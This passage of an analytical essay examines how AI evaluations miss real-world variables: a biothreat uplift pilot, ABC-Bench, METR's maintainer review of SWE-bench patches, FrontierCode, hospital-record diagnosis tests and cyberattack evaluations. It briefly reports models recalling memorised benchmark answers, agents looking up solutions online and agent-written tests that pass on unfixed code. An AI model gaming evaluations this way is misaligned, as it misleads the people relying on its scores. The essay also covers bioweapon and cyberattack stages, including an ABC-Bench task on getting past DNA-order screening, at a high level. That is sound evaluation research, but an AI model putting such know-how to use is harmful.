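In the operational-security category, no response reached 6 on all three ratings. The sample is too small to conclude from this that the model knew the science but couldn't help anyone avoid discovery.

The paper doesn't give the number of responses in each category, but the percentages make it possible to work it out. For operational security, 6.9% passed on hazard, 31.0% on completeness and 72.4% on accuracy. These correspond to 2, 9 and 21 responses out of 29. The same method gives the other numbers in the third column of this table:

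| Category | Questions in the schema | Pilot responses (inferred) | At or above 6 on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination | 181 | 173 | 8.7% |
| Target selection | 91 | 62 | 12.9% |
| Agent determination | 133 | 159 | 8.2% |
| Acquisition | 279 | 208 | 7.7% |
| Production | 268 | 318 | 9.7% |
| Weaponization | 113 | 119 | 16.0% |
| Delivery and execution | 171 | 142 | 14.1% |
| Attack enhancement | 30 | 18 | 5.6% |
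| Operational security | 95 | 29 | 0.0% |

If the true rate were 10%, a sample of 29 would contain no such response about 5% of the time, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. But this is only one of nine categories, and another, attack enhancement, has an even smaller sample. If all nine had a true rate of 10%, the chance that at least one would have no such responses would be about 19%. A chi-squared test on all nine, which estimates how often chance alone would produce differences this large, gives roughly 9%. Both calculations treat the responses as independent. The results are consistent with the team's view that the model didn't perform drastically differently across categories.

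The other operational-security figures don't form a clear pattern either. The category had the lowest share of accurate responses, at 21 out of 29, compared with 87.7% overall. If its true share were also 87.7%, a result this low would occur about 2% of the time. That is suggestive, but less so because this was the lowest of nine results. The category also had the highest share of responses that scored at least 8 for completeness, at six out of 29. It doesn't contain all the operational work, either. Target selection and delivery also involve planning outside the laboratory, and their responses were the most likely to pass on hazard, at about 25% compared with 17.8% overall.

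Operational security had 7% of the questions in the schema but, by the inferred numbers, only about 3% of the 942 responses in the final analysis. The search filter may have removed many of its prompts, or there may have been fewer good candidates. Estimating a rate of around 10% to within five percentage points would take about 140 responses, nearly five times as many as the pilot had in this category. A team that adds an operational factor should reserve enough prompts for it before filtering the rest.

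The pilot's overall percentages probably give extra weight to responses that belong to more than one category. The nine categories add up to 1,228 responses, more than the 942 analysed, so some responses apparently count in several categories. This would explain a claim that 124 responses passed the lower threshold on the combined risk score, when the reported 10.1% of 942 is only 95. The number that passed in each category adds up to 124, which is 10.1% of 1,228.

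The second problem is with the "either" measure, which Ackerman and colleagues suggest as an upper bound on risk. It should count a response that passes on hazard, or on both accuracy and completeness. The overall figure is 47.6%, but the category figures range from 75.9% to 94.4%, and an average can't be lower than all the numbers averaged. For operational security, the definition allows at most $6.9 + 31.0 = 37.9\%$, but the table lists 75.9%. Each category's figure equals or slightly exceeds its share of accurate responses, as one would expect if the category calculation counted responses that passed on *any* of the three ratings. The overall figure fits the stated definition, so it is safer to use.

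The pilot produced a wider profile of one model than a biology test would, but it doesn't show that earlier tests misjudged models. To show that, the team would have to run several models on both an older suite and the new one, and find that the new prompts changed the models' ranking or led to a different decision about risk. It would be even stronger evidence if the new score better predicted what people could do with the models. Ackerman and colleagues recommend combining the suite with red-team exercises.

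In *BioVeil MATRIX*, Provatas, Self and colleagues (2026) call the framework an important step towards realistic threat scenarios, but they criticise it for centring on tasks and lacking an explicit scale for how far a model's help escalates, from general education to a workable plan. Their own rival framework includes such a scale. The hazard and completeness ratings partly overlap with this scale, but it could make clearer why two equally accurate answers differ in danger.

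### Using expert judgement or past plots

The schema depends heavily on what occurred to its experts, who had worked on real threat assessments or studied past cases. As far as the team knows, nobody involved had planned a biological attack. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that they had to rely on second-hand knowledge and deduction, and that a motivated attacker might find an approach they missed.

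Records of past plots are another source of tasks. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, set out seven design principles for biosecurity tests of AI agents. The first is to measure capabilities that could help an attacker, using threat models informed by historical attempts as well as by what new technology might allow. For the historical part, they cite a University of Maryland database of incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. The other principles are to:

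- test models as agents with tools;
- cover a diverse range of capabilities;
- choose tasks that correspond to steps on a path to harm;
- score the results objectively and reproducibly;
- make the tests quick to run in large numbers;
- specify human comparison groups precisely.

Some of these principles conflict. ABC-Bench has three tasks: designing DNA fragments, getting past the screening of DNA orders, and programming a laboratory robot. An automatic grader marks all three, and the models outscored the median human expert on each. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can do most of the work by writing code, and that the tasks don't cover every step on the path. Their list of relevant capabilities includes purchasing materials, which none of the tasks covers. Objective scoring and speed therefore conflict with covering the whole path, which would involve suppliers, colleagues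 and the authorities.

The emphasis on code may also have exaggerated the models' lead. The human experts had to write programs for work they would normally do with specialised design tools or by hand, and some lost marks for coding errors. Liu and colleagues recommend letting people use their usual methods in future comparisons.

Unlike a list drawn up by experts, historical records can show how often a factor stopped a real group. An evaluator could note where each recorded attempt failed, sort the failures into the nine categories, and compare the number of failures in each category with the number of prompts. A category with many failures and few prompts would be a good place to add more prompts. The two approaches overlap, since the hints that Ackerman's team gave its question writers often referred to past weapons programmes.

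The records are biased, however, because they are more likely to include plots that the authorities discover than plots that a group quietly abandons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that discovery and technical failure end equal numbers of plots, and that the records include 90% of the discovered plots but only 30% of the technical failures. Discovery would then account for 75% of recorded failures, although it caused only half of all failures. Old cases also reflect the tools available at the time. If AI removes a technical obstacle that used to stop groups early, more of them may reach later operational steps, which the records barely cover.

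## Replacing automatic tests with the standard used at work

The biothreat team couldn't compare its experts' ratings with real decisions. Software projects make that comparison possible because their maintainers, the people responsible for the code, regularly decide whether to accept proposed changes. An evaluator can keep a suite's tasks and have maintainers grade the results.

### What SWE-bench Verified tests

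SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) that a developer resolved with a patch (a set of changes to the code). An agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own patch.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the automatic grader runs two kinds of test. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others already pass on the old code and check that the patch hasn't broken the features they cover. The agent never sees the tests and gets credit only if its patch passes all of them.

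The tests come from the developer who fixed the problem, so they can reject a different fix that also works. In one problem from the original SWE-bench, the program ignored an option called "copy" that users could set. To pass, an agent's patch had to produce a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't read.

OpenAI and the SWE-bench team made SWE-bench Verified to remove such problems. They had 93 software developers screen 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each, and dropped any problem in which even one reviewer reported a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the 500 problems they kept, compared with 16% on the original suite. The new suite has a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty.

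Even the screened suite covers a small part of software work. Fewer than 10% of its problems would take an experienced developer more than an hour, and *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes its focus as simple bug fixes in familiar projects. The tests also miss much of what a maintainer would look at. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists duplicated logic, unnecessary complexity and fragile assumptions among the faults a patch can have and still pass.

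### A first comparison with 18 tasks

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared tests with human review on 18 issues from two large projects. The issues came from METR's trial of developer speed and had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's patches and judged that none was ready to be merged into the project without changes.

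Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. None of the four included adequate tests, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar checks. One didn't implement the core of the task correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four patches mergeable, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on an issue.

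Four patches are too few to establish a merge rate. If half of all patches that pass the tests were mergeable, a sample of four would still contain none about 6% of the time. METR advised against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and they had no human-written patches to check how strict they were being.

### Putting maintainers in the grader's place

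METR fixed these weaknesses in a study it published in March 2026. It recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the suite's 500 problems, and models pass the tests about as often on those 95 as on the full set. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Evaluators in other fields could copy most of the procedure:

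1. *Keep the outputs and change the grader.* METR used patches that Epoch AI had already collected by running the models on the suite. Any difference in score therefore comes from the grading.
2. *Reproduce the real decision.* The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted a patch or requested changes. They also gave their main reason for a rejection and estimated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable.
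3. *Hide the source.* METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a patch came from a person or a model. They saw several patches for the same issue, but METR spread these over separate rounds and found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient with repetition.
4. *Include work that has already met the standard.* METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had really merged.
5. *Check some of the outputs that failed the tests.* METR had maintainers review 31 such patches, and otherwise assumed that they would reject any patch that failed.

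The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 patches that passed the tests, so the other 31 presumably failed.

The blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might remember a patch that the project had merged, or recognise a model's style. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks that projects normally run on new code, because METR had put the patches into old versions of the projects where those checks no longer worked. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests in the patches, since nobody had told the agents to write any. This favoured the models, because missing tests were the most common fault in METR's earlier study.

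### Adjusting for the reviewers' strictness

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which corresponds to 32 out of 47, although the projects had merged every one. Some rejections of AI patches therefore say more about the reviewers than about the models. METR corrects for this by dividing a model's merge rate $M$ by the rate for human patches $H$:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{M}{H}, \qquad \text{for example } \frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%$$

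Maintainers accept 68% of the human patches, so a model whose patches they accept 34% of the time scores 50% of the human baseline. Dividing by the human baseline doesn't change test scores, because every human patch passes the tests.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points lower than the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The averages behind these two gaps can be worked out from them. If $S$ is the average test score, then

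$$S - M = 34.9, \qquad S - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2$$

which gives an $M$ of about 23% and an $S$ of about 58%. Maintainers would therefore have merged a patch for about 23% of the issues, or 33% of the human baseline, when the test scores suggested that the models had resolved 58%.

METR's standard error understates the uncertainty because it treats the 68% baseline as exact. With a sample of 47, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%. Across that range, the adjusted gap runs from about 16 to 30 points, so it is clearly above zero but could be much smaller or larger than 24.

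Dividing by the baseline also assumes that reviewers never accept a bad patch. Suppose they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones. A model with a 34% merge rate would have written good patches for $(34 - 10)/(68 - 10)$, or 41%, of the issues, so the adjusted rate of 50% would be too high. An evaluator could estimate how often reviewers accept bad patches by including some with known faults among the patches they review.

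The maintainers' estimates of progress suggest that the gap isn't only due to missing finishing touches. METR recalculated the scores by counting a patch as a success if the maintainers judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a threshold that about 85% of the human patches met. The models' adjusted scores were still roughly half their test scores.

### What the maintainers objected to

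METR sorted the rejections into three main groups: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project, and failure to resolve the issue. Code quality covers factors that the tests omit entirely, such as style and the project's own conventions. The tests are supposed to catch the other two problems, so those rejections show that the tests were incomplete even as a measure of working code.

The balance between these faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to resolve the issue. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures were less serious, because patches that would previously have failed the tests were now faulted only for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially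 worse than that of the Anthropic models.

GPT-5's weakness changes its position when METR converts the results into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

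GPT-5 ranks second when automatic tests grade the work but ties for last when maintainers do. The exact figures are uncertain because the suite's problems cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond it. METR trusts only the general finding that tests greatly overstate the time horizon.

These results don't show that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, because each had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. Most of the 47 human patches had been through that process, so METR doesn't treat the study as a fair comparison of people and AI. METR also expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The study provides evidence about how much of the models' first-attempt work a project could use, which a company needs to know if it plans to merge patches with little supervision. A company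 whose engineers will send patches back for revision would need a study that includes the revisions.

The gap also varied by project, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the study can't separate the project's standards from the reviewer's. Having two maintainers of the same project review the same patches would help to tell them apart.

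### Why the trend is less certain

METR also estimated that the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. The standard error was 5.5, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 20 and includes zero.

The estimate also depends on including GPT-5. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1 and an interval from about −20 to 28. The difference also varied by project, as the merge rate grew more slowly than the test score for Sphinx and pytest but seemed to grow faster for scikit-learn.

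Even if the 9.6-point difference is real, METR's data are compatible with maintainers accepting a constant share of the patches that pass. METR's adjusted and unadjusted trends together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted merge rates by about 18. If the merge rate had always been 58% of the test score, its average share, it would have risen by about 16 points a year, and the gap in points would have grown simply because scores were rising. A constant proportional penalty of this kind wouldn't distort relative growth.

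### Tests that reject correct patches

Maintainers can also accept work that fails the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they found. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the audited problems (82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500) had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. The true total may be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362.

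In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests require details of the original solution. For example, one issue is a request for a tool to read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a patch that does the same job under another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. For example, one patch to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the agent reads about only one.

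If all 82 problems were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, but this doesn't mean that models had solved nearly every solvable problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and there were signs that it had seen some of the answers in training. On one problem, its reasoning included a detail that the tests required but the issue didn't state, and which appeared in the project's later release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. Memorised answers can offset the points that models lose to unfair tests, and it's impossible to tell by how much from the overall score.

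METR's check of patches that failed the tests looks much more reassuring. The 31 patches covered 27 issues, and only one issue (3.7%) had a patch that the tests rejected but maintainers found valid.

Selection probably explains much of the difference from OpenAI's 59.4%. OpenAI looked at problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed, and an unfair test is one of the more likely reasons for repeated failure. METR's patches came from a pilot and a later check and weren't a random sample. Some may have come from weaker models that failed fair tests.

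The two figures also count different things. OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted issues where the tests actually rejected a patch that a maintainer would merge. Suppose ten of METR's 27 issues had unfair tests, and the agents wrote working patches for five of them. Maintainers accepted only about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, so they might accept two of these five. METR found one, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

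METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every failed patch makes its gap slightly too large. A fuller estimate of the adjusted merge rate is

$$R = \frac{sa + (1-s)b}{h}$$

where $s$ is the share of patches that pass the tests, $a$ and $b$ are the shares of passing and failing patches that maintainers accept, and $h$ is the share of human patches they accept. The averages above give $s = 0.58$, $a = 0.39$ and $h = 0.68$. With METR's assumption that $b = 0$, $R$ is 33%. With $b = 1/27$, it is 36%, and the gap shrinks to about 22 points. One case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, which would cut the gap to about 13 points. METR made a similar correction using the 3.7% figure and found that its results hardly changed. A larger random sample of failed patches would be a cheap way to make the estimate firmer.

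Repairing the unfair tests wouldn't close the gap either. Test scores would rise because more working patches would pass, but maintainers would still reject many of those patches for poor quality.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, whose problems are longer and more realistic, but later audited that suite too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by people and AI agents judged 27.4% of the 731 public problems broken, and a separate review by five engineers per problem put the figure at 34.1%. Some tests were again too strict, but others were too lax and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the problems, more than twice the share in the other review. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. It says the faults arose partly because developers wrote the tests to check one specific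 change while talking to one another, and didn't intend them as a general standard.

### Newer models

The most recent model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and no one appears to have published a direct replication with models from 2026. The closest follow-up is FrontierCode, a suite from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects and set out what a patch must do to be merged. They spent over 40 hours on each task. Tests and language models then check new patches against the maintainers' criteria, so nobody has to read every patch.

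Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. In one task, the agent must send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text either way, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line. The maintainer counts this as a blocker, though an ordinary test of the output would miss it.

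FrontierCode also guards against faults that caused trouble in the older suites. A language model adapts the tests to the names an agent has chosen, which should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that, outside benchmarks, some of the tests agents add to their patches pass on the unfixed code.

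In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These are weighted quality scores, so they aren't comparable with METR's merge rates. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, now lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on the hardest 100 tasks in version 1.1, using Cognition's data. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the new version gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up a solution online, so the rise from 34.3% to 54.6% is only a rough guide to progress.

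Cognition has a commercial interest in the suite, and some of its claims are hard to check. It has kept the tasks private to avoid contamination, and its announcement gives 81% as both the reduction in false passes compared with SWE-Bench Pro and the reduction in all grading errors compared with other leading benchmarks. Lu and colleagues say that maintainers would approve any patch that meets the criteria, but they report no blinded review and no acceptance rate for human patches. Cognition could test the claim with METR's procedure, by asking maintainers who had no part in writing the criteria to review a sample of passing and failing patches mixed with merged human ones.

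## Adding variables from patient, security and company records

METR's maintainers had to review every patch afresh, but real-world records can sometimes supply an omitted variable without new reviews. Patient files show which tests doctors ordered, incident reports show how attacks unfolded, and release logs show what happened to code after it was written. However, nobody kept these records to evaluate AI, so they also leave things out.

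### The procedure

1. *Choose the outcome.* Write down the claim that people base on the current score, and look for a recorded outcome that bears on it directly. If the claim is about finished software, releases are a better outcome than lines of code. Check that the outcome meant the same thing throughout the period.
2. *Match the records to the test's tasks.* The closest match turns each record into a task, as when a patient's file becomes a case to diagnose. If that isn't possible, compare the records and the tasks by category, such as the stage of an attack, as one could with past plots and biothreat prompts.
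3. *Add the missing variables.* A variable can become something the system has to deal with during the task, a weight for how common or costly each kind of task is, or a later outcome to measure.
4. *Rerun the evaluation.* Test the same systems with and without the new variable, and keep the instructions, budget and grading the same.
5. *Compare the conclusions.* Decide before the rerun whether a different score, a different ranking or a different decision would count as a change.

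Weights are the cheapest addition because they need no new runs. If $s_j$ is a system's success rate on tasks of type $j$, and $w_j$ is the share of recorded cases of that type, the reweighted score is

$$s_{\text{records}} = \sum_j w_j s_j$$

If a system settles 90% of simple insurance claims and 40% of disputed ones, it scores 65% on a suite with equal numbers of each. For an insurer whose files are 80% disputed claims, the reweighted score is 50%. Reweighting can't help when no task contains the variable, which is why it recovered only part of the difference for the Army's gun turret.

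### Medicine: making the model ask for information

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024) used hospital records to build a test in which the model has to decide what to find out, as a doctor in an emergency department does. Medical licensing exams leave out this decision because they give the candidate every relevant fact and a list of possible answers.

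The test uses the records of 2,400 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital covering 2008 to 2019. All the patients came to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain and had one of four conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis. The model reads the patient's account of the illness, then requests a physical examination, laboratory tests or scans. A program looks up each result in the patient's file and returns it. When the model is confident enough, it gives a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

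In a second version of the test, the model gets all the relevant information at once. Both versions use the same patients, so comparing them shows how much the model's performance drops when it has to gather the information itself.

| Model | All information supplied | Model asks for information | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% | 13.3 |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% | 12.9 |
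| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% | 11.2 |

The omission made every score too high but didn't change the ranking. Some of the loss came from models that skipped important tests. OASST asked for pancreatic enzymes in only 56.5% of pancreatitis cases, and WizardLM asked for a physical examination in only 63.9% of all cases, although the guidelines for all four conditions call for one. Some of the loss may have come from mistakes that had little to do with medicine. When requesting information, the models made a formatting error once every two to four patients, and they also tried to use tools that didn't exist.

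Hager and colleagues also compared the models with four hospital doctors on 80 of the patients. Three German doctors, who were still in training, averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. The models' averages were 16 to 25 points below the doctors'. Most models matched the doctors on appendicitis, the easiest of the four diagnoses, but fell behind on others.

The doctors and the models in this comparison both received all the information. Doctors might also do worse if they had to choose the tests themselves, so the study doesn't show how far the models were behind doctors in the more realistic version.

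Testing on real patient files also revealed weaknesses that short, tidy cases would miss. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on cholecystitis rose by 18.5 percentage points when it was given only the radiologist's report and the patient's history instead of the full file. Changing the order of the same information changed its accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. The models recognised low laboratory results between 26.5% and 70.2% of the time when given the normal range with each result.

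#### What the files leave out

A patient's file contains only the tests that the doctors ordered. If a model asked for a different one, the program could not provide the result. Hager and colleagues argue that the file must contain enough information because it covers everything the hospital gathered during the stay. That is reasonable for a model that follows the doctors' approach, but a model that took a sensible alternative would lose marks. The recorded diagnosis is also the answer key, so a model that corrected a doctor's mistake would be marked wrong.

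The researchers excluded anyone whose records lacked a physical examination, laboratory tests or an abdominal scan, and included only patients whose pain came from one of the four conditions. A model that diagnoses one of these conditions in everyone would therefore perform better here than in a real emergency department, where it might send healthy people for surgery. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that a model would have to handle every possible cause of abdominal pain before it could work alone.

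Experts' conclusions can also leak into the files. The researchers deleted the radiologists' stated conclusions and masked any remaining mention of the diagnosis. But 82.7% of the radiology reports for appendicitis still directly described an enlarged, dilated or fluid-filled appendix, so a person had already done the difficult step of interpreting the scan. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance* raises a similar concern about an earlier version of the database, whose discharge summaries may still make a diagnosis obvious after researchers have tried to remove it.

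Privacy rules prohibited the team from sending the records to outside companies such as OpenAI or Google, so the study covers Llama 2 and models derived from it but not GPT-4. Anyone who reuses the records now also has to consider whether a newer model was trained on them or on papers about them. Testing on patients admitted after the model's training cutoff would be safer, provided the hospital's practice hasn't changed so much that they aren't comparable to the earlier patients.

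#### Whether the conclusion still holds

Llama 2 is several generations old, so these scores don't show how current models would do. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, a 2025 study with data from a single institution, is much more favourable. It reports high diagnostic accuracy for OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 and says they have "immense potential" in clinical decisions. The study didn't examine how the models would fit into a hospital's information systems, and it calls for clinical trials before hospitals adopt them.

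Cancer patients' records can include written recommendations from a team of specialists. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, describes a study in which Dehdab and colleagues compared GPT-4o's treatment plans with such a team's decisions on 138 patients with soft tissue sarcoma. Experts rated the agreement as substantial, but the model invented some information and differed from the team on chemotherapy and the order of treatments. This kind of comparison can't show whether the model's plan would have been better for the patient, because it treats the team's decision as the correct answer.

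Agreement with a recorded decision also doesn't show that a model would have ordered the right tests to reach it. The claim that models diagnose worse than doctors therefore needs retesting, but the warning about supplying all the information in advance still applies to new tests. Running both versions of Hager's test on a current model would show whether the 11- to 13-point loss has shrunk. An evaluator could follow the privacy rules by running the model on the hospital's own computers.

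Neither version would show whether patients recover. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 overview, says the evidence on diagnostic safety is limited partly by its reliance on retrospective or simulated cases and by a shortage of data on patient outcomes.

### Cybersecurity: finding the expensive stages

An attack on a computer network rarely leaves a single neat record that an evaluator can turn into a task. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) matches records to tests by stage of attack. The Google DeepMind team analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of real intrusions. They chose seven common types of attack from these sources, such as phishing and denial of service, and divided each into the seven stages of a standard model of cyberattacks.

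To find out which stages of an attack take the most work and money, the team asked ten of Google's offensive-security experts to imagine a colleague of median skill, working without AI, repeating 13 major attacks since 2010. The experts estimated the days of work and other expenses for each stage, and a second expert checked or commented on every case. The team called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total.

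| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious tools) | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (such as taking data) | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation (using a weakness to get in) | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

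The shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be averages over all 13 attacks. They can serve as weights. If AI cuts the cost of stage $j$ by a fraction $r_j$, the total cost falls by

$$\text{saving} = \sum_j w_j r_j$$

On these figures, halving the cost of weaponization would save an attacker about 18%, nearly twice as much as eliminating the cost of exploitation. Tests that cover only exploitation would miss most of the possible savings.

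Thirteen attacks are a small sample, and leaving out the 2020 attack on SolarWinds reduces the share for actions on objectives from 17.6% to 11.0%. The estimates are also for a professional at Google. A beginner might be unable to complete one stage however much they spent, and AI that made it possible would matter far more than that stage's share of an expert's costs implies.

#### What the extra stages changed

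The team then ran Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, on 50 challenges covering four groups of skills, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on operational security (which includes avoiding discovery), 30% on developing malicious software, 11.1% on gathering information, and 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. These percentages fit counts of 6 out of 15, 3 out of 10, 1 out of 9 and 1 out of 16, which add up to 11 out of 50.

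The model would have scored about 6% on an evaluation of exploitation alone, compared with 22% on the whole suite. If the operational security and exploitation challenges were equally hard, a gap as large as the one between them would arise by chance about 4% of the time. However, their difficulty may have differed, as Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that avoiding discovery depended less than exploitation did on long sequences of perfectly typed commands.

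They conclude that evaluators pay too little attention to evasion and to keeping access to a system. They were still reassured about this model because they thought it couldn't give attackers a breakthrough, so the added stages changed the profile of its abilities but not the decision about its risk.

The cost survey gives less support to the emphasis on evasion. The team considers evasion most relevant to later stages such as installation and command and control, which were the two least costly in the survey. This may be because experts can evade detection at little cost, or because the most careful attackers are missing from the records.

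#### Correcting for attacks that nobody detected

Security records, like records of past plots, overrepresent detected attacks. Records of AI use have a further gap. One of their main sources covers only known state-linked groups using Google's Gemini, so it leaves out groups that Google hadn't identified or that used another company's model.

If the records contain $n_j$ attacks of type $j$, and an attack of that type has a chance $d_j$ of entering the records, the estimated true number is

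$$\hat N_j = \frac{n_j}{d_j}$$

Suppose an evaluator has records of 80 noisy attacks and 20 stealthy ones, and defenders detect 80% of noisy attacks but only 10% of stealthy ones. Dividing the records by the detection rates gives an estimated 100 noisy attacks and 200 stealthy ones, so stealthy attacks make up a fifth of the records but two-thirds of the estimated total. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so an evaluator should try a range of values and see whether the same stages remain important.

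Security companies and journalists have written at length about famous attacks, so a model could solve a task based closely on one by using published accounts in its training data. DeepMind's team used unpublished challenges from an outside company to reduce this risk.

### A simulated network with nobody defending it

Testing skills separately shows which ones a model has, but not whether it can combine them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

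The scores rose quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported in May 2026 that the best model finished the network in six of ten attempts and solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten.

The simulation has no active defenders or defensive software, and it doesn't penalize the model for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore limits its claim about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks that the attacker can already reach. DeepMind's suite, by contrast, includes challenges in avoiding detection, but most of its score comes from separate problems, so a model doesn't have to stay hidden through one long attack.

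Defenders could make a 32-step attack much less likely to succeed. If each step had an independent 98% chance of going unnoticed, the whole attack would go unnoticed 52% of the time. At 95% per step, that would drop to 19%. If detection always ended the attack, a 60% success rate would fall to about 31% in the first case and 12% in the second.

A security team's alert logs could supply more realistic figures, including how long staff take to respond. But an evaluator can't just check the logs of earlier test runs for actions that would have raised an alarm, because detection had no consequences in those runs. The models might act differently if an alarm could end the attempt.

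*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of isolated challenges and described plans for networks with defensive tools. In July 2026, AISI reported that its simulated networks still lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts. It plans to add monitoring and real-time response. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends tests with active defenders.

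Testing models on a copy of a working system also adds realism. In a two-week exercise, AISI had models search a staging version of its research platform for configuration errors, and its staff fixed several real problems found in the search. The exercise measured how well models help defenders more directly than how well they attack, but the same approach could give attack evaluations a network as untidy as one that people use.

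### Incidents as evidence of missing tasks

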